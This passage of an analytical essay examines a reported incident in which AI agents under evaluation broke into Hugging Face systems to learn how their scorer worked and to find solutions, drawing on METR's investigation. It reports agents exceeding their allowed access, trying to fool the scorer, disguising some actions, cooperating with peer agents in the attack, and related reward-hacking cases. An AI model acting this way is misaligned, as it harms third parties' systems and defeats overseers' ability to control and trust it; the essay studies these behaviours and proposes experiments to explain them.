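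METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. Earlier accounts had assumed that they wanted to steal solutions. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

To find out why agents joined, METR examined the transcripts of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records.

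Two-thirds of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, which could help them get information. Instrumental convergence predicts this, since access helps an agent get information that it can use to improve its score.

These figures are rough because METR had AI agents classify the motives and didn't have time to check the results carefully. It also found that the model it used for analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Agents had disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were all small tests. Dharna and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model's written reasoning reliably shows how it reaches its decisions.

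### Information as a means to a score

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of passing a test, and learning how the scorer works would raise that to 70%. If the agent cares only about passing, the information is worth 0.3 of a pass to it. Once it is certain to pass, the information is worth nothing to it, whereas an agent that wants to understand the scorer for its own sake would still value the information just as much.

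Some of the ExploitGym agents' decisions fit the first pattern closely. One agent considered an experiment that could have told the others more about the scorer. It called off the experiment after estimating that the trick it was testing would help in less than 5% of cases, while the risk of spoiling its own submission might be more than 20%. An agent that wanted only information would have considered how much it could learn, and would have cared about the risk to its submission only if failing would stop it from learning other things.

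Other agents did the opposite and gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Some of their experiments produced results only after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so it would never see them, as several agents noted. An agent with an epistemic goal has no reason to end its own run for a discovery that only others will learn about. These agents wrote about helping their "peers", or reasoned that their own chance of passing was already close to zero.

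If we treat the whole group as one agent, the sacrifices make sense as a way of gathering knowledge, but they make equal sense as a way of getting more passes. The projects that used the information were mostly attempts to fool the scorer. The agent that coordinated many of these projects seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when a search there found nothing that could help with the test, though METR warns that the agent may simply have run out of budget around then.

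But METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined it in the broad hope of finding something interesting to share. It classified 44 of the 100 agents as exploring opportunistically. In METR's paraphrase, one agent decided to do some work for its "intellectual value" and added that it might also help a peer.

That is the closest any of these agents came to expressing an interest in knowledge for its own sake, but it is weak evidence because exploring without a definite plan also makes sense for an agent that needs a lucky find to pass. These agents were scored on completing a task, unlike the game-playing agents trained on curiosity alone.

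The incident is therefore good evidence that needing to know something can lead capable agents to break into other people's systems. It doesn't show that an agent that only wanted knowledge would do so, although such an agent could need the same information and so have the same reason to break in. The difference would have mattered to Hugging Face mainly because it affected when the attack ended. An agent that wanted to pass would have had no reason to continue once it was sure of passing, while one that wanted to understand as much as possible could have gone on to look for other information.

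### Unclear limits, rewards and imitation

Unclear limits are a plausible explanation for the AI Scientist's behaviour, because it received the time-out as a problem to fix. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI controller learned to keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known not to do this, but nobody had told the controller.

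This explanation doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well. OpenAI's instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw in its target program. METR found agents acknowledging that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the email social engineering.

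A training process that rewards finished tasks could produce agents that treat such limits as obstacles. Reward alone can have this effect. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that researchers were training, by trial and error, to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents instead learned to leave the area where they had control, because the game's own software then fought for them and they collected the reward without learning to fight.

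The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack also seems to have appeared during OpenAI's own research. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI traced it to May, more than two months before the attack, and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. If breaking out helped the models finish tasks during training, the rewards would have reinforced it, but the timing alone doesn't show that this happened.

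The agents' generosity towards one another is harder to explain by a reward for finishing their own tasks. METR says their training sometimes included collaborating with other agents, which might explain some of it.

The third possibility is that the agents were imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes examples of programmers raising time limits and hackers sharing what they find. Imitation seems particularly likely for the AI Scientist, since extending the limit is a normal thing for a programmer to try when a program times out. The StarCraft agents learned this kind of behaviour by trial and error, so imitation isn't necessary for it, but it could still be enough to produce the behaviour in a language model.

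These explanations can also work together. A model may pick up a trick from human writing, and training may then reward the model for using it. The plan in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers both reinforcement learning and pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text, so it doesn't show which one OpenAI considers more to blame.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

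Researchers could rerun a test like ExploitGym and change one condition at a time. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts about whether agents will go beyond their limits to get information:

| Explanation | The limits are clear | The agent is sure it has already passed | The model hasn't yet had reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards finished tasks | It continues | It stops | It is rare |
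| Unclear limits | It stops | It stops | No clear prediction |
| Imitation of people | It continues where people often would | It mostly stops | It is already common |
| A final goal of knowledge | It continues | It continues | No clear prediction |

The Hugging Face attack was already close to a test with clear limits, and many agents continued. The most informative test for an epistemic goal is one the agent has already passed, but this would be hard to arrange because the agent has to believe it has passed. The ExploitGym agents had answers that would have been good enough, but they kept searching because they doubted those answers. An observer who knew only that the answers were correct might have mistaken the agents for knowledge seekers.

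Researchers could avoid part of this difficulty by offering an agent a choice between a guaranteed pass with no explanation of the scorer and a guaranteed fail with a full explanation. An agent that wants only a good score should take the pass, and one that wants only to understand the scorer should take the explanation. The agent would still have to trust the offer, and researchers would have to make sure that it didn't want the explanation to use in a later test.

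Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning requires the developer's help. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR's investigation of the attack didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR also couldn't run new tests on the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.
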